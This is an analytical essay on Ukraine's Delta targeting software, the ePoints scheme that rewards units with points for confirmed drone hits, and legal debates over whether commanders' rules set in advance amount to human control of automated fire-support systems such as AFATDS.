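Mission Control's numbers measure activity, since a strike mission can miss and several missions can go after one target. Crews entered about 196,000 results of all kinds a month at the start of 2026 and more than 1.8 million in September. Confirmed hits had only doubled by June, so much of this ninefold rise probably came from units that had just begun to enter their flights.

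None of these totals includes attacks on the wrong object, or targets that an officer looked at and decided to leave alone.

### From three days to a few minutes

Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, made the best-known claim about Delta's speed in a Business Insider article that The Lowdown Blog (2025) reposted. He said that before Delta it could take up to 72 hours from detecting a target to passing on the data for a strike, and that it now takes minutes.

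A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova of a much smaller improvement. He said artillery once took at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a unit reported an enemy position, and now takes three to five. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* then presented his artillery figure as the time for a drone strike.

Five minutes is more than 800 times faster than 72 hours, but four times faster than 20 minutes. Myronenko was describing a near-worst case, and the time he gave did not include firing. The chief of staff's figure is a better guide to what changed for a unit whose commander could already approve the mission.

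The dates do not fit Myronenko's explanation well either. He said the long delays came before Delta was introduced, but in March 2026 the 8th Corps described waits of up to three days as a problem it had only just solved. By then Delta had been compulsory for seven months and had included Target Hub since at least August 2025, so having the software was evidently not enough to end the waits.

Other technology also gets credit for the same time savings. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute cycles of under five minutes to the Starlink satellite network. They also report that Armor, another Ukrainian program for coordinating fire, cut coordination from more than 25 minutes to between five and seven. A unit may use Delta, Starlink and Armor, and nobody has published a test that separates their effects.

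### When the shared map is wrong

A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in five minutes, so even a five-minute process can leave its position out of date. Delta records the time of each sighting, so users can filter out old ones. But it also keeps every sighting, and a user who forgets to filter could send a drone to a place the truck left the day before.

Duplicate reports can also create false targets. If two crews see the same howitzer from different angles and mark it 150 metres apart, the map may show two guns, and a drone crew could attack the second marker after another crew has destroyed the only gun there. Combining nearby markers avoids this but may hide a real second gun. Andreasen recommends attaching every new observation to the existing record, which works only if somebody recognises that both describe the same object.

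A wrong classification can spread quickly because everyone uses one record. The advantage Andreasen sees, that each user "inherits the work already completed", also means that users inherit mistakes. In the older process, every headquarters that retyped a report could introduce an error, but retyping also gave one more person a chance to question the target. With Delta, a strike crew can check a target by opening the video and messaging the person who reported it, whereas an AFATDS gun crew usually has only coordinates and a description. These checks take time, which many crews may not have at 6,700 confirmed hits a day.

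Stolen accounts are a greater danger on a map that many people share. Someone with a stolen account might see where Ukrainian crews are working, or enter a false target. Soldiers often use their own or donated phones, and CSIS found that the ministry's protected environment for military apps, which lets administrators wipe a lost phone remotely, was still voluntary. Delta uses strong log-in checks and gives each user only certain permissions, and RFE/RL (2026) reports that the forces limit access for fear of leaks. The ministry says an independent assessment found that Delta still met all cybersecurity standards after Vezha and Avengers joined it, but users could still be tricked into giving up their passwords.

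Delta also needs the internet. It stores its data on servers abroad, where Russian missiles cannot reach them, and front-line units connect mainly through Starlink. Ukraine had as many as 200,000 Starlink terminals by October 2025. Kostiuk and colleagues consider this reliance on one company, SpaceX, a serious risk because it controls where the service works and on what terms. In October 2026, for example, SpaceX still blocked Starlink on Ukrainian drones flying faster than 161 kilometres an hour.

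Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, told CEPA, another Washington think tank, that Delta can work offline. A disconnected tablet may well keep showing its last map, but it can't receive other crews' new sightings, so the positions it shows gradually go out of date. Andreasen wants units to practise with all these failures, including decoys and conflicting reports, before they rely on such a system in battle.

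### Should the US Army buy it?

Andreasen argues that the US Army should license Delta now and connect it to its existing systems. An American drone crew may have to report a target by voice or chat and send a screenshot to a staff section. Soldiers there enter the target in a command program, analysts may develop it in an intelligence system, and someone types it into AFATDS. If a step takes place on a classified network, the company commander or allied crew who needs the result may not be able to access it. He considers Maven the closest American equivalent, but in his experience it has not given front-line crews the same simple, shared view.

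He also notes that Ukrainian forces have used Delta through more than four years of full-scale war, including jamming and cyberattacks, which no American trial can reproduce. At a US Army training centre in Germany, he writes, a platoon-sized Ukrainian force stopped an American armoured brigade. CEPA describes a similar result in Estonia in 2025, when ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta to an exercise and the drone forces eliminated two battalions in a day. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta joined every drone, sensor and weapon in one network and that the American system did not.

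These exercises are impressive, but they tested Delta together with the Ukrainians' experienced crews, extensive practice with drones and, in Germany, commanders' permission to act. Measuring Delta's contribution would require the same crews to repeat the exercise without it, and neither account reports such a comparison.

Andreasen himself calls the lesson organisational, which may be the best reason to doubt that buying Delta would achieve what he wants. Trainers found that American brigades kept control centralised even though AFATDS could send a target straight to a gun. The 8th Corps kept its long approval process for months after Delta became compulsory. An American brigade that licensed Delta without changing who may approve an attack could have a very good map of targets and still have to wait for permission to attack them.

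The war in Ukraine also suits a shared map unusually well. The front has moved slowly, so crews can watch the same ground for months and build a record of each object. An American division advancing through unfamiliar towns, as in Iraq in 2003, would start with few such records and might have thousands of protected places to check.

Delta would not replace AFATDS. Published descriptions of Delta do not include calculating how much ammunition a target needs or asking a neighbouring headquarters to clear the fire. Without a reliable connection between the two systems, soldiers would again have to retype coordinates. Such a connection looks achievable, since Delta has already exchanged data with TOPAZ, the Polish system that controls some of Ukraine's howitzers.

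Andreasen proposes that exercises measure the time from detection to a correct decision about whether to attack. This would be more informative than any of the ministry's figures, because a fast attack on the wrong vehicle would count as a failure.

The German army may be the first to try something like it. *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (hartpunkt, 2026) reports that Germany plans to develop Delta further with Ukraine and test it with its own forces. The two defence ministers signed a letter of intent in Berlin in November 2026. According to *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), Germany will use the system without access to Ukraine's combat data. German troops would have the software without the Ukrainian crews or their map of the front, so their trials could separate the effect of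 the software from that of its experienced users.

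## Points for confirmed hits in Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

Units can also earn new drones for hits that Delta records. In August 2024 the Ukrainian government began a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, which gives units points for hits they can prove on video. They spend the points in an online weapons shop. Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped devise the scheme as minister of digital transformation and is now defence minister, wanted it to motivate tired crews and to send equipment to those who used it best.

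### From a strike to a new drone

After hitting a target, a crew normally needs two recordings, one from the attack drone as it approaches and one from a second drone that films the result (Shevko, 2025, *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*). The unit uploads both to Delta. Reviewers in Kyiv check the time stamps and the damage, then decide whether the target counts as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. One reviewer told the BBC that concealed artillery was the hardest to judge (*Kill Russian soldiers, win points*).

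The points belong to the unit, so soldiers cannot spend them on themselves. At first, units could convert them into cash for equipment. UNITED24 Media reports that since August 2025 units have logged in through Delta to Brave1 Market, a shop run by the government's defence technology agency, Brave1, and that the agency also took over checking the hits. The defence ministry pays the manufacturers.

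In June 2025, 1.3 points bought a basic attack drone, 4.5 bought one with a thermal camera, and 43 bought a Vampire, which can carry about 15 kilograms of explosives (Barker, 2025, *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*).

The shop has grown quickly. Mukhina reported in November 2026 that units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment, presumably paying for some of it with ordinary money, which the shop also accepts. That month the National Guard said it had accumulated more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). A point therefore buys roughly $115 of equipment.

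### What each target is worth

The full list of point values is now classified, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), but officials and commanders have disclosed enough of them to show how the list has changed. The newest figures come from Brave1's director, Andrii Hrytseniuk, in Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*.

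| Target | 2024 | June to August 2025 | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2, then 6 from October | 6 or 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Soldier wounded | Not given | Not given | 8 | 12 for any "casualty" |
| Soldier captured | Not given | 10 times a kill | 120 | Not given |
| Drone pilot killed | Not given | 3.2, then 25 | 25 | Twice an infantryman |
| Tank destroyed | Not given | 40 | 40 | 40 |
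| Tank damaged | Not given | 20 | 20 | 20 if immobilised |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | Not given | Up to 50 | Up to 70 | Not given |

Sources disagree on some of these figures. A battalion commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a tank earned eight points, though the other accounts agree on 40. Shevko gives a soldier's original value as three points. Barker says a soldier's value rose from six points to 12 in May 2025, while Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government page, says the reward doubled that September. Shevko was already writing about 12 points in early June, so the earlier date fits better, unless the government announced the change long before it took full effect.

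In September 2025 the government also began awarding points for deliveries by ground robots, according to dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program*. In 2026 it extended points to snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones, and added a multiplier for innovative use of uncrewed systems, according to *Updated e-Points system* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

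Under the newest change, which Ukrinform reported on 5 December 2026, small air defence units earn five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered Shahed as for hitting an ordinary, piston-engined one. The Shahed is a long-range Russian attack drone. The ministry said that at first only aircraft could shoot down the jet versions effectively, but units now had fast interceptor drones and automatic turrets. It wanted the points to encourage units to use them.

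### A price list as a way of pairing

The points list gives each target a numerical value, which the assignment formula requires. The shop puts the weapon's cost on the same scale, as Pytlak and colleagues suggested for assignment programs. But no software in this scheme orders a crew to attack a particular target.

In an invented example, a crew with one basic drone can see a tank and a soldier. The drone has a 60 percent chance of killing the soldier and a 15 percent chance of destroying the tank, which it otherwise leaves undamaged. The table uses the published values for a soldier, keeps the tank at 40 points and subtracts 1.3 points for the drone.

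| Points for killing a soldier | Expected points from the soldier | Expected points from the tank | Soldier, after paying for the drone | Tank, after paying for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 6 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 6 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

If the soldier is worth two points, attacking him uses up slightly more value than it earns, so a crew that cared only about points would leave him alone. At six points he is worth a drone, but the tank still gives a better return. The preference switches to the soldier at ten points, so at 12 he is the better target, although the drone, the crew and the two targets have not changed.

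AFATDS used a staff's target values to rank missions and propose weapons. Ukraine gives its values to the people who choose the targets, and they can consider things the list leaves out. If the tank is about to break through a trench line, the crew can attack it anyway, or their commander can order them to. A drone commander with the call sign Stun, whose regiment ranked sixth in September 2025, told Barker, "We go where we're needed — not chasing after points."

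The list also applies across a far larger area than an American high-payoff target list, which a division's staff writes for one plan. A tank is worth the same 40 points in a quiet sector as in front of a brigade that has run out of anti-tank missiles.

Even with perfect point values, crews who each try to maximize their own points can miss the best overall plan. In the earlier example with two weapons and two targets, weapon 1's crew could expect 8 points at target A and 4.2 at target B, but the best plan assigns it to B. The crew would have to give up nearly half its expected points for the two crews to achieve more together.

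### Did the prices change what crews attacked?

Fedorov says they did. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," he told the BBC, without giving figures.

Shevko describes a case in which points may have influenced crews' choice of targets. When hitting a soldier earned few points, some crews chased armoured personnel carriers and ignored infantry who were getting dangerously close. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, held monthly meetings with leading drone commanders, and after a heated debate at one of them the reward for an infantryman rose to six points. The generals evidently thought the point values mattered. But Shevko was writing an opinion article and does not count how often crews made this choice. A crew might well go after an armoured carrier without any reward, since it can bring up a whole squad.

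Officials and newspapers most often quote the figure for September 2025, when units reported more than 18,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones, twice as many as in October 2024. The Independent linked the increase to the rise from six points to 12. But other things had also changed in those 11 months. Barker reports that some infantry units had set up drone teams to join the scheme, which would raise the count even if no crew changed its preferences.

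Russian tactics had changed too. Hrytseniuk told The Washington Post that drones were destroying vehicles so quickly that Russian forces pulled them back from the front and relied on small groups of infantry. One of Stun's pilots said vehicles had become extremely rare, and that when one appeared there was "basically a line of drones waiting to strike it". Crews would have attacked more soldiers and fewer vehicles even if the points had stayed the same. Since officials raised the points for a soldier in response to the same Russian tactics, it is very hard to separate the effect of the points from the effect of the tactics.

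The yearly totals do not show whether the higher point value for soldiers had much effect. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026) reports 819,737 confirmed hits in 2025, almost 240,000 of them (29 percent) on people. In *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), the ministry claims more than 2 million hits by mid-November 2026 and more than 320,000 soldiers killed or seriously injured, or about 16 percent. So crews hit more soldiers each month in 2026, but soldiers made up a smaller share of all hits. The higher point value may have had little effect, or crews may just have been shooting down many more Russian drones.

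A better test would be to introduce a new point value in some brigades a few months before others and compare what the two groups attacked. The ministry could do this with the data it already collects, though it might not want to delay a reward it believes in.

### Rivalry between units

Crews argue about who deserves the points. Stun described disputes in group chats after several units had attacked the same vehicle, and a soldier named Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits. He also said some units deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Under the published point values, the second attack could still earn points, but a drone used to finish off an abandoned tank can't be used against a working one.

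Shevko reports that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, and that others moved drones from quiet sectors to places with more targets. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands Stun's regiment, replied that a minority of selfish commanders were at fault. He said that his regiment and a National Guard brigade had destroyed three vehicles together, and that each commander had insisted the other take the credit for a disputed one.

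The government has since started rewarding crews for sharing targets. Fedorov explained in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* that reconnaissance crews can earn points by marking a target on the map for another unit's drone to attack. This gives a crew a reason to share a target it cannot reach, but it may still prefer to keep targets within its reach for itself.

Successful units also get more equipment, which helps them earn more points. A pilot, Denys N., compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a team without money never catches up. Brave1's figures for May 2026 partly support him, since two units, the security service's Alpha group and the brigade known as Madyar's Birds, earned 18 percent of the 914,101 points awarded. But these units may also be the best at using drones, and one of the scheme's aims was to direct equipment to such units.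 Points were never the only source of supply, and in mid-2025 many units got only about a fifth of their drones through them.

### Hits without proof and work without points

Crews earn points only for hits they can prove. Rostyslav, who serves in a drone regiment that attacks targets 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, told Shevko that missions his unit could not confirm did not count. If a drone has a 30 percent chance of destroying a rocket launcher worth 70 points, the attack has an expected value of 21 points. If a second drone can film the result only one time in five, the expected value falls to 4.2 points. That is less than the 7.2 points for the infantryman in the earlier example, assuming that hit is always filmed. The need for proof therefore pushes crews towards targets close to the front, even though the list ranks the launcher far higher.

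The checks stop some doubtful claims. In December 2024 a brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's best-known drone units, and others working in the same area questioned its figures, according to *Destruction rating*, an article on the news site Censor.net. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that reviewers had rejected 40 percent of some units' claims from April 2026. According to dev.ua, he also said that he had created an audit team to check claims at command posts first, and that pilots sometimes had to fly again to confirm a hit. A rejected claim may be false, or it may be a real hit with a missing video. A second flight helps to establish which, but it takes a drone away from other work.

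Some useful work earns no points. The pilot who described the line of drones told Barker that another team had beaten his to an armoured vehicle, so his team burned the log raft the vehicle was towing. The Russians could have used the raft to cross a river, but his team got "no points for rafts." In June 2025 Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, complained that the list rewarded killing "cannon fodder" but gave crews no reason to look for the air defence systems that shot down Ukraine's scarcest aircraft and drones.

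Officials raised the points for hitting drone pilots soon afterwards, and crews kept attacking air defences. ArmyInform's *Record 'ePoints'* (2026) reports that crews hit about 130 air defence and radar systems in December 2025, along with more than 33,000 soldiers. There are far fewer radars than soldiers, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers whether crews neglected radars. The argument continued in early 2026, when Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a Ukrainian company, wrote that Ukraine was fixated on infantry and losing the ability to strike deeper. Brovdi blamed a lack of resources, as Gusiev reports in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*.

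In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) sees these problems as cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. He wants armies to debate every change in the points as a strategic decision. Ukraine's government does seem to treat such changes as important, since it made the December 2026 change by amending a cabinet resolution. But most point values are now secret, so people outside the government can say little about whether they are right.

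### Deaths, prisoners and surrender

Stun called the scheme "a brutal game — human lives turned into points". Dymytro thought it came from a twisted habit of turning everything into profit, even death. When Barker asked Fedorov whether it was dehumanising, he replied that the inhumane thing was starting a full-scale war in the 21st century. His answer rightly blames those who started the war, but does not address how the scheme might affect the people who earn the points. Other soldiers welcomed it for practical reasons. One told the BBC that it helped his unit replace lost drones.

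In *Gamifying War* (Articles of War, 2026), Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, concludes that the Ukrainian scheme appears lawful, because it rewards attacks that the law already permits and does not tell crews to ignore an enemy's rights. The older law of war condemned "outlawry", which meant declaring that anyone might kill a particular enemy without regard to his legal protections. Britain's military manual still extends the ban to rewards for killing or wounding all enemies, or a class of them such as officers. Taken literally, that seems to cover Ukraine's 12 points for any soldier and 25 for a drone pilot. Alcala notes that the main treaties do not mention outlawry and that other countries' manuals leave it out.

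The British manual allows rewards for capturing enemies unharmed, and Ukraine awards ten times as many points for a prisoner as for a kill, partly because it can exchange prisoners for its own. At the values published in October 2025, a prisoner earns 120 points and a kill earns 12. A crew with a 60 percent chance of killing a soldier can therefore expect 7.2 points, so trying to capture him earns more on average if it works more than 6 percent of the time. In July 2025, 17 Russians surrendered to drones and a ground robot near Kharkiv, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. At the October values, capturing them would have earned 2,040 points, enough for 47 Vampire drones, compared with 204 points for killing them.

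Capture is often impossible, though, because somebody has to guide a surrendering soldier to Ukrainian troops, and an attack drone may reach him within seconds. The Washington Post describes a video from April 2026 that a National Guard brigade submitted for points. A Russian soldier sees the drone when it has almost reached him, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. The recording then ends, and a second one shows his body.

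The law protects a soldier who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. A man who raises his hands while running may be surrendering or just terrified, and the pilot may have had no time to turn away. Alcala worries that in such doubtful cases the promise of a reward could affect how a soldier interprets what he sees. He also points out that the videos could help investigators find unlawful attacks and prosecute those responsible. That would require someone to watch the videos for signs of surrender, but the reviewers whom the BBC and Barker describe were checking whether the target was hit or destroyed.

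## Whether rules set in advance count as human control, 2012 to 2026

A commander who enters priorities into AFATDS in the morning cannot see later changes at the target, as the drone pilot could when a Russian soldier threw up his hands, though the pilot may have had only a moment to react. If the software then sends a mission to the guns without stopping for human review, the last person to consider whether that kind of target should be fired on may have done so hours earlier.

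People who defend setting rules in advance argue that the commander exercised his judgment when he wrote them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must judge each attack in its own circumstances. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who studied air defence systems, argue that armed forces have become used to much weaker control than either side assumes.

### What the law asks of an attacker

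The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine has ratified it. The United States has not, but the Pentagon accepts the same three duties in broadly similar terms in its law of war manual.

Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse that holds enemy shells may therefore stop being a military objective once the shells are removed.

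Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Someone has to estimate both for each attack, and the treaty gives no formula for comparing them.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

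Lawyers generally judge these duties by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so the duties don't require perfect knowledge. A staff can write part of each duty into its settings, but another part depends on facts that may change afterward.

| Duty | What a staff can enter beforehand | What depends on the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Protected places, excluded target types, and how accurate a report must be | Whether this object is what the report describes, and whether its crew is surrendering |
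| Proportionality | A limit on the civilian harm acceptable for a type of target | How many civilians are nearby, and what this attack would achieve |
| Precautions | A preference for guided shells near buildings, or a demand for a recent look at the site | Whether anyone can check in time, and whether to cancel |

The duty to choose weapons carefully applies to weapon-target pairing. If one guided shell and a volley of ordinary ones would both destroy a rocket launcher, an attacker who has both must consider which would endanger fewer civilians. But an AFATDS setting that fixes the type of shell and number of volleys for all rocket launchers applies equally to one in an empty field and one beside a house, unless another rule distinguishes them.

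### A mission that passes every rule

Suppose a division expects rocket attacks. At six in the morning its staff give rocket launchers a value of 100 and "immediate" precedence, and set no intervention point for immediate targets. They draw a no-fire area around the hospital in a nearby village. They look at drone video of a farm outside the village, see that its barn is empty, and leave it unmarked.

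At half past one, 40 people fleeing the fighting take shelter in the barn. At two o'clock, a radar traces rockets to a launcher 60 metres from the barn.

The radar's report meets the target selection standards because it is two minutes old and accurate to within 50 metres. The farm is beyond the coordinated fire line, no friendly troops are near it, and the hospital is a kilometre away. AFATDS chooses a battery in range and sends it an order to fire 24 ordinary shells. Nobody has considered the people in the barn, although every check has worked as the staff intended.

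The launcher is a lawful target, but whether attacking it is proportionate depends on how likely the shells are to hit the barn and what the launcher is about to do. An attack might be lawful even with the 40 people in the barn if the launcher is preparing to fire at a crowded town, but it would be much harder to justify if the launcher has run out of rockets. An officer who knew about the people might use a guided shell or wait for the launcher to drive away.

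In the first days of the US war with Iran in 2026, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility. The list was reportedly out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The mistake concerned distinction, because the building was no longer a military target, whereas the launcher by the barn still is. In both cases, though, a stored description was out of date. NOTUS does not say who could have checked the school's listing or whether software relied on it.

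### When the commander decides in advance

Defenders of advance rules can argue that they let people make the judgment when they are best able to make it. A commander preparing his settings can consult a lawyer, study the map and argue with his staff, while an officer at an intervention point may have 30 seconds and other decisions waiting. The rules also tie the decision to a named commander, and staffs can rehearse them before anyone fires. Armies accepted something similar long before computers, when commanders approved barrages hours before the guns opened fire.

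Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, made a legal case for autonomous weapons in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). These weapons go further than AFATDS because no crew fires them. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that a person still decides what such a weapon may attack and when to use it. They also suggested that commanders could set a cautious limit on civilian harm for each type of target, which people would adjust as the battle changed.

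The best-known official wording on the subject is in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Both *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and its successor, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The mention of commanders allows for judgment before the battle, and "appropriate" lets the amount vary with the weapon and the situation.

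Neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the reference to human judgment but criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it revised the text. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version doesn't either, but people often read more into the directive than it contains. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must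 normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, though the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need.

The directive's definitions also suggest that a list of target types is not enough for human control. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may rank those targets and time the shots. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. By this standard, the staff in the invented mission chose only a class of target when they entered "rocket launchers", and no person selected the launcher beside the barn. The gun crew fired the shells, but someone or something else had chosen the coordinates.

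The kind of limit on civilian harm that Schmitt and Thurnher proposed would not have stopped the mission. If the commander had ruled out attacking a launcher when the attack was likely to kill more than five civilians, the software would have compared that limit with the number on file for the barn, which was zero.

How often this goes wrong depends partly on the age of the information. Suppose civilians have a 2 percent chance of moving into an empty building in any given hour. Eight hours after a check, the chance that they have arrived is about 15 percent. In 50 missions near such buildings, a staff relying on checks eight hours old would be wrong in about seven or eight, compared with about one if the checks were an hour old.

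The commander could write a better rule that forbids fire within 200 metres of any building unless someone has watched the building in the past ten minutes, and sends every other mission that close to a building to an officer. The 4th Infantry Division's map areas worked roughly this way in 2001, sending targets in towns to a commander with a lawyer beside him. The directive similarly requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions and, if they cannot, to stop or get further input from the operator.

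Such a rule would probably have delayed the mission at the farm. It works by making someone look again, which strongly supports the view that rules set in advance are not enough.

### Judging each attack

The ICRC, which has a special role in promoting the law of war, holds that the three duties bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that a program cannot take them over. In a 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict*, the ICRC extended this position to decision-support systems, software that helps people decide but does not itself fire. It accepted that such systems could help people protect civilians, for example by giving them better information about who is nearby, but warned that wrong or misunderstood results could lead to unlawful attacks. It also said that people must keep making the judgments the law requires.

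Much of the support for this position comes from the wording of the treaty. A "concrete and direct" advantage is hard to assess for launchers in general, because destroying one that is about to fire achieves more than destroying one that has broken down. The duty to cancel an attack also depends on somebody still being able to do so. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that this duty applies only to people who have the authority and practical possibility to stop the attack. If a staff removes every stop, the only such person between the radar and the guns may be a battery officer who knows nothing about the barn.

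The ICRC's 2021 recommendations on autonomous weapons would allow some weapons to fire without a person deciding at that moment, within limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. One purpose of these limits is to let a person judge a specific attack. The recommendations also suggest using such weapons only where there are no civilians, and making sure that people can supervise them and switch them off. In practice, then, the ICRC and defenders of advance rules disagree partly about how long a judgment remains valid. A person who approves an attack on one launcher within the next ten minutes knows much more about the circumstances of that attack than a person who approves an attack on any launcher before nightfall.

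At the farm, the ICRC's approach would require an officer to consider this attack and make whatever checks were feasible. If he sent a drone and it arrived in four minutes, he might see people outside the barn, or only the barn's roof. If the launcher was about to fire again, he might reasonably decide that he could not wait. He could then attack lawfully without learning about the 40 people. A fresh judgment improves their chances, but how much depends on what the officer can find out.

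Human review of every drone strike would take only a small share of Ukraine's army. Ukrainian drone crews recorded more than 1.8 million results in September 2026, or about 60,000 a day. Even if every result had been a strike, spending four minutes reviewing each would have taken 4,000 hours a day. That is 500 people working eight-hour shifts, in an army of several hundred thousand. Delay is a bigger problem than the number of targets, especially for a battery that fires on a radar detection and, unlike a drone crew, may have no picture of the target.

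### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Both views assume that a person who is supposed to exercise judgment can do so. Bode and Watts questioned this in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), published by the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies and the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and examined well-known accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

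Bode and Watts argue that standards can change without anyone deciding to change them. Over several decades, engineers automated one task after another, usually because attacks were getting faster. Operators went from doing the work to supervising it, which left them a small but extremely demanding role. As armed forces designed, bought and trained with these systems, they came to treat that role as normal. Governments could then point to air defence as proof that people were already in control. In their view, this practice sets an unwritten standard for later weapons before diplomats have agreed on a written one.

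The Pentagon's directive gives their argument some support. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from the special senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack and engage only objects such as missiles. The operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Patriot crews had that power in 2003, but their batteries still shot down two friendly aircraft.

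Bode and Watts want operators to understand how a system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question what the system proposes. These conditions are stricter than a rule that someone must approve each attack.

Suppose the staff in the invented mission had set a stop, giving an officer 30 seconds to review the order. His screen shows a launcher, a battery in range and no restriction on the map. He may understand AFATDS very well, but he knows nothing about the barn and has no reason to suspect a problem, so he presses "accept". The records show that a person approved the attack, but the result for the people in the barn is the same.

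A common reply is that Bode and Watts measure real weapons against an ideal. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had raised this concern in a 2015 paper on "meaningful human control", warning against a standard so high that weapons armies have long used without controversy would fail it. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), and in 2022 the Pentagon gave Horowitz the job of updating it.

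Their warning is persuasive for artillery. The officer in a fire direction centre that worked by hand never saw the target either, and it is hard to show that control has declined without a record of how good it used to be. Accidents are also a poor guide to ordinary practice, and the 3rd Infantry Division raised the standard in Iraq by checking every radar detection.

But Bode and Watts seem right that a weapon's long use is not evidence that people control it well. The Army's confidence in Patriot after the 1991 war is an example. Bode and Watts's study makes a good case that air defence operators often had less control than their job descriptions implied. It is unclear whether the same has happened in artillery. Finding out would take records of what officers at intervention points knew and how often they said no.

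### Software that recommends but does not fire

Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out the software that pairs weapons with targets. It covers weapon systems, including those with some automated functions, and excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons. It also excludes unguided munitions, such as the 24 ordinary shells in the invented mission. AFATDS, a howitzer and its crew arguably form a weapon system together, but a command program that serves many kinds of weapon does not fit the definition well.

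International talks have a similar gap. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons, but a program that sends an order to a human crew is outside the main subject. Two broader texts cover such programs. A non-binding political declaration, launched by the United States in 2023 and joined by dozens of governments, covers military AI in general, including decision support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI, but created no new duties.

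In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and called for a review every year after that. It requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise such judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

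The memorandum covers AI throughout the military, not just in weapons. It uses the definition of AI in a US statute, which begins with machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. AFATDS arguably fits that description, although it follows rules written by a staff and does not learn from data. The definition then describes systems that build models of their surroundings, which fits AFATDS less well.

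The US Senate Armed Services Committee went further that month in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS, the draft would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's phrase from weapons to at least some decision-support software and give it the force of law. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing people's central role in decisions about force into law.

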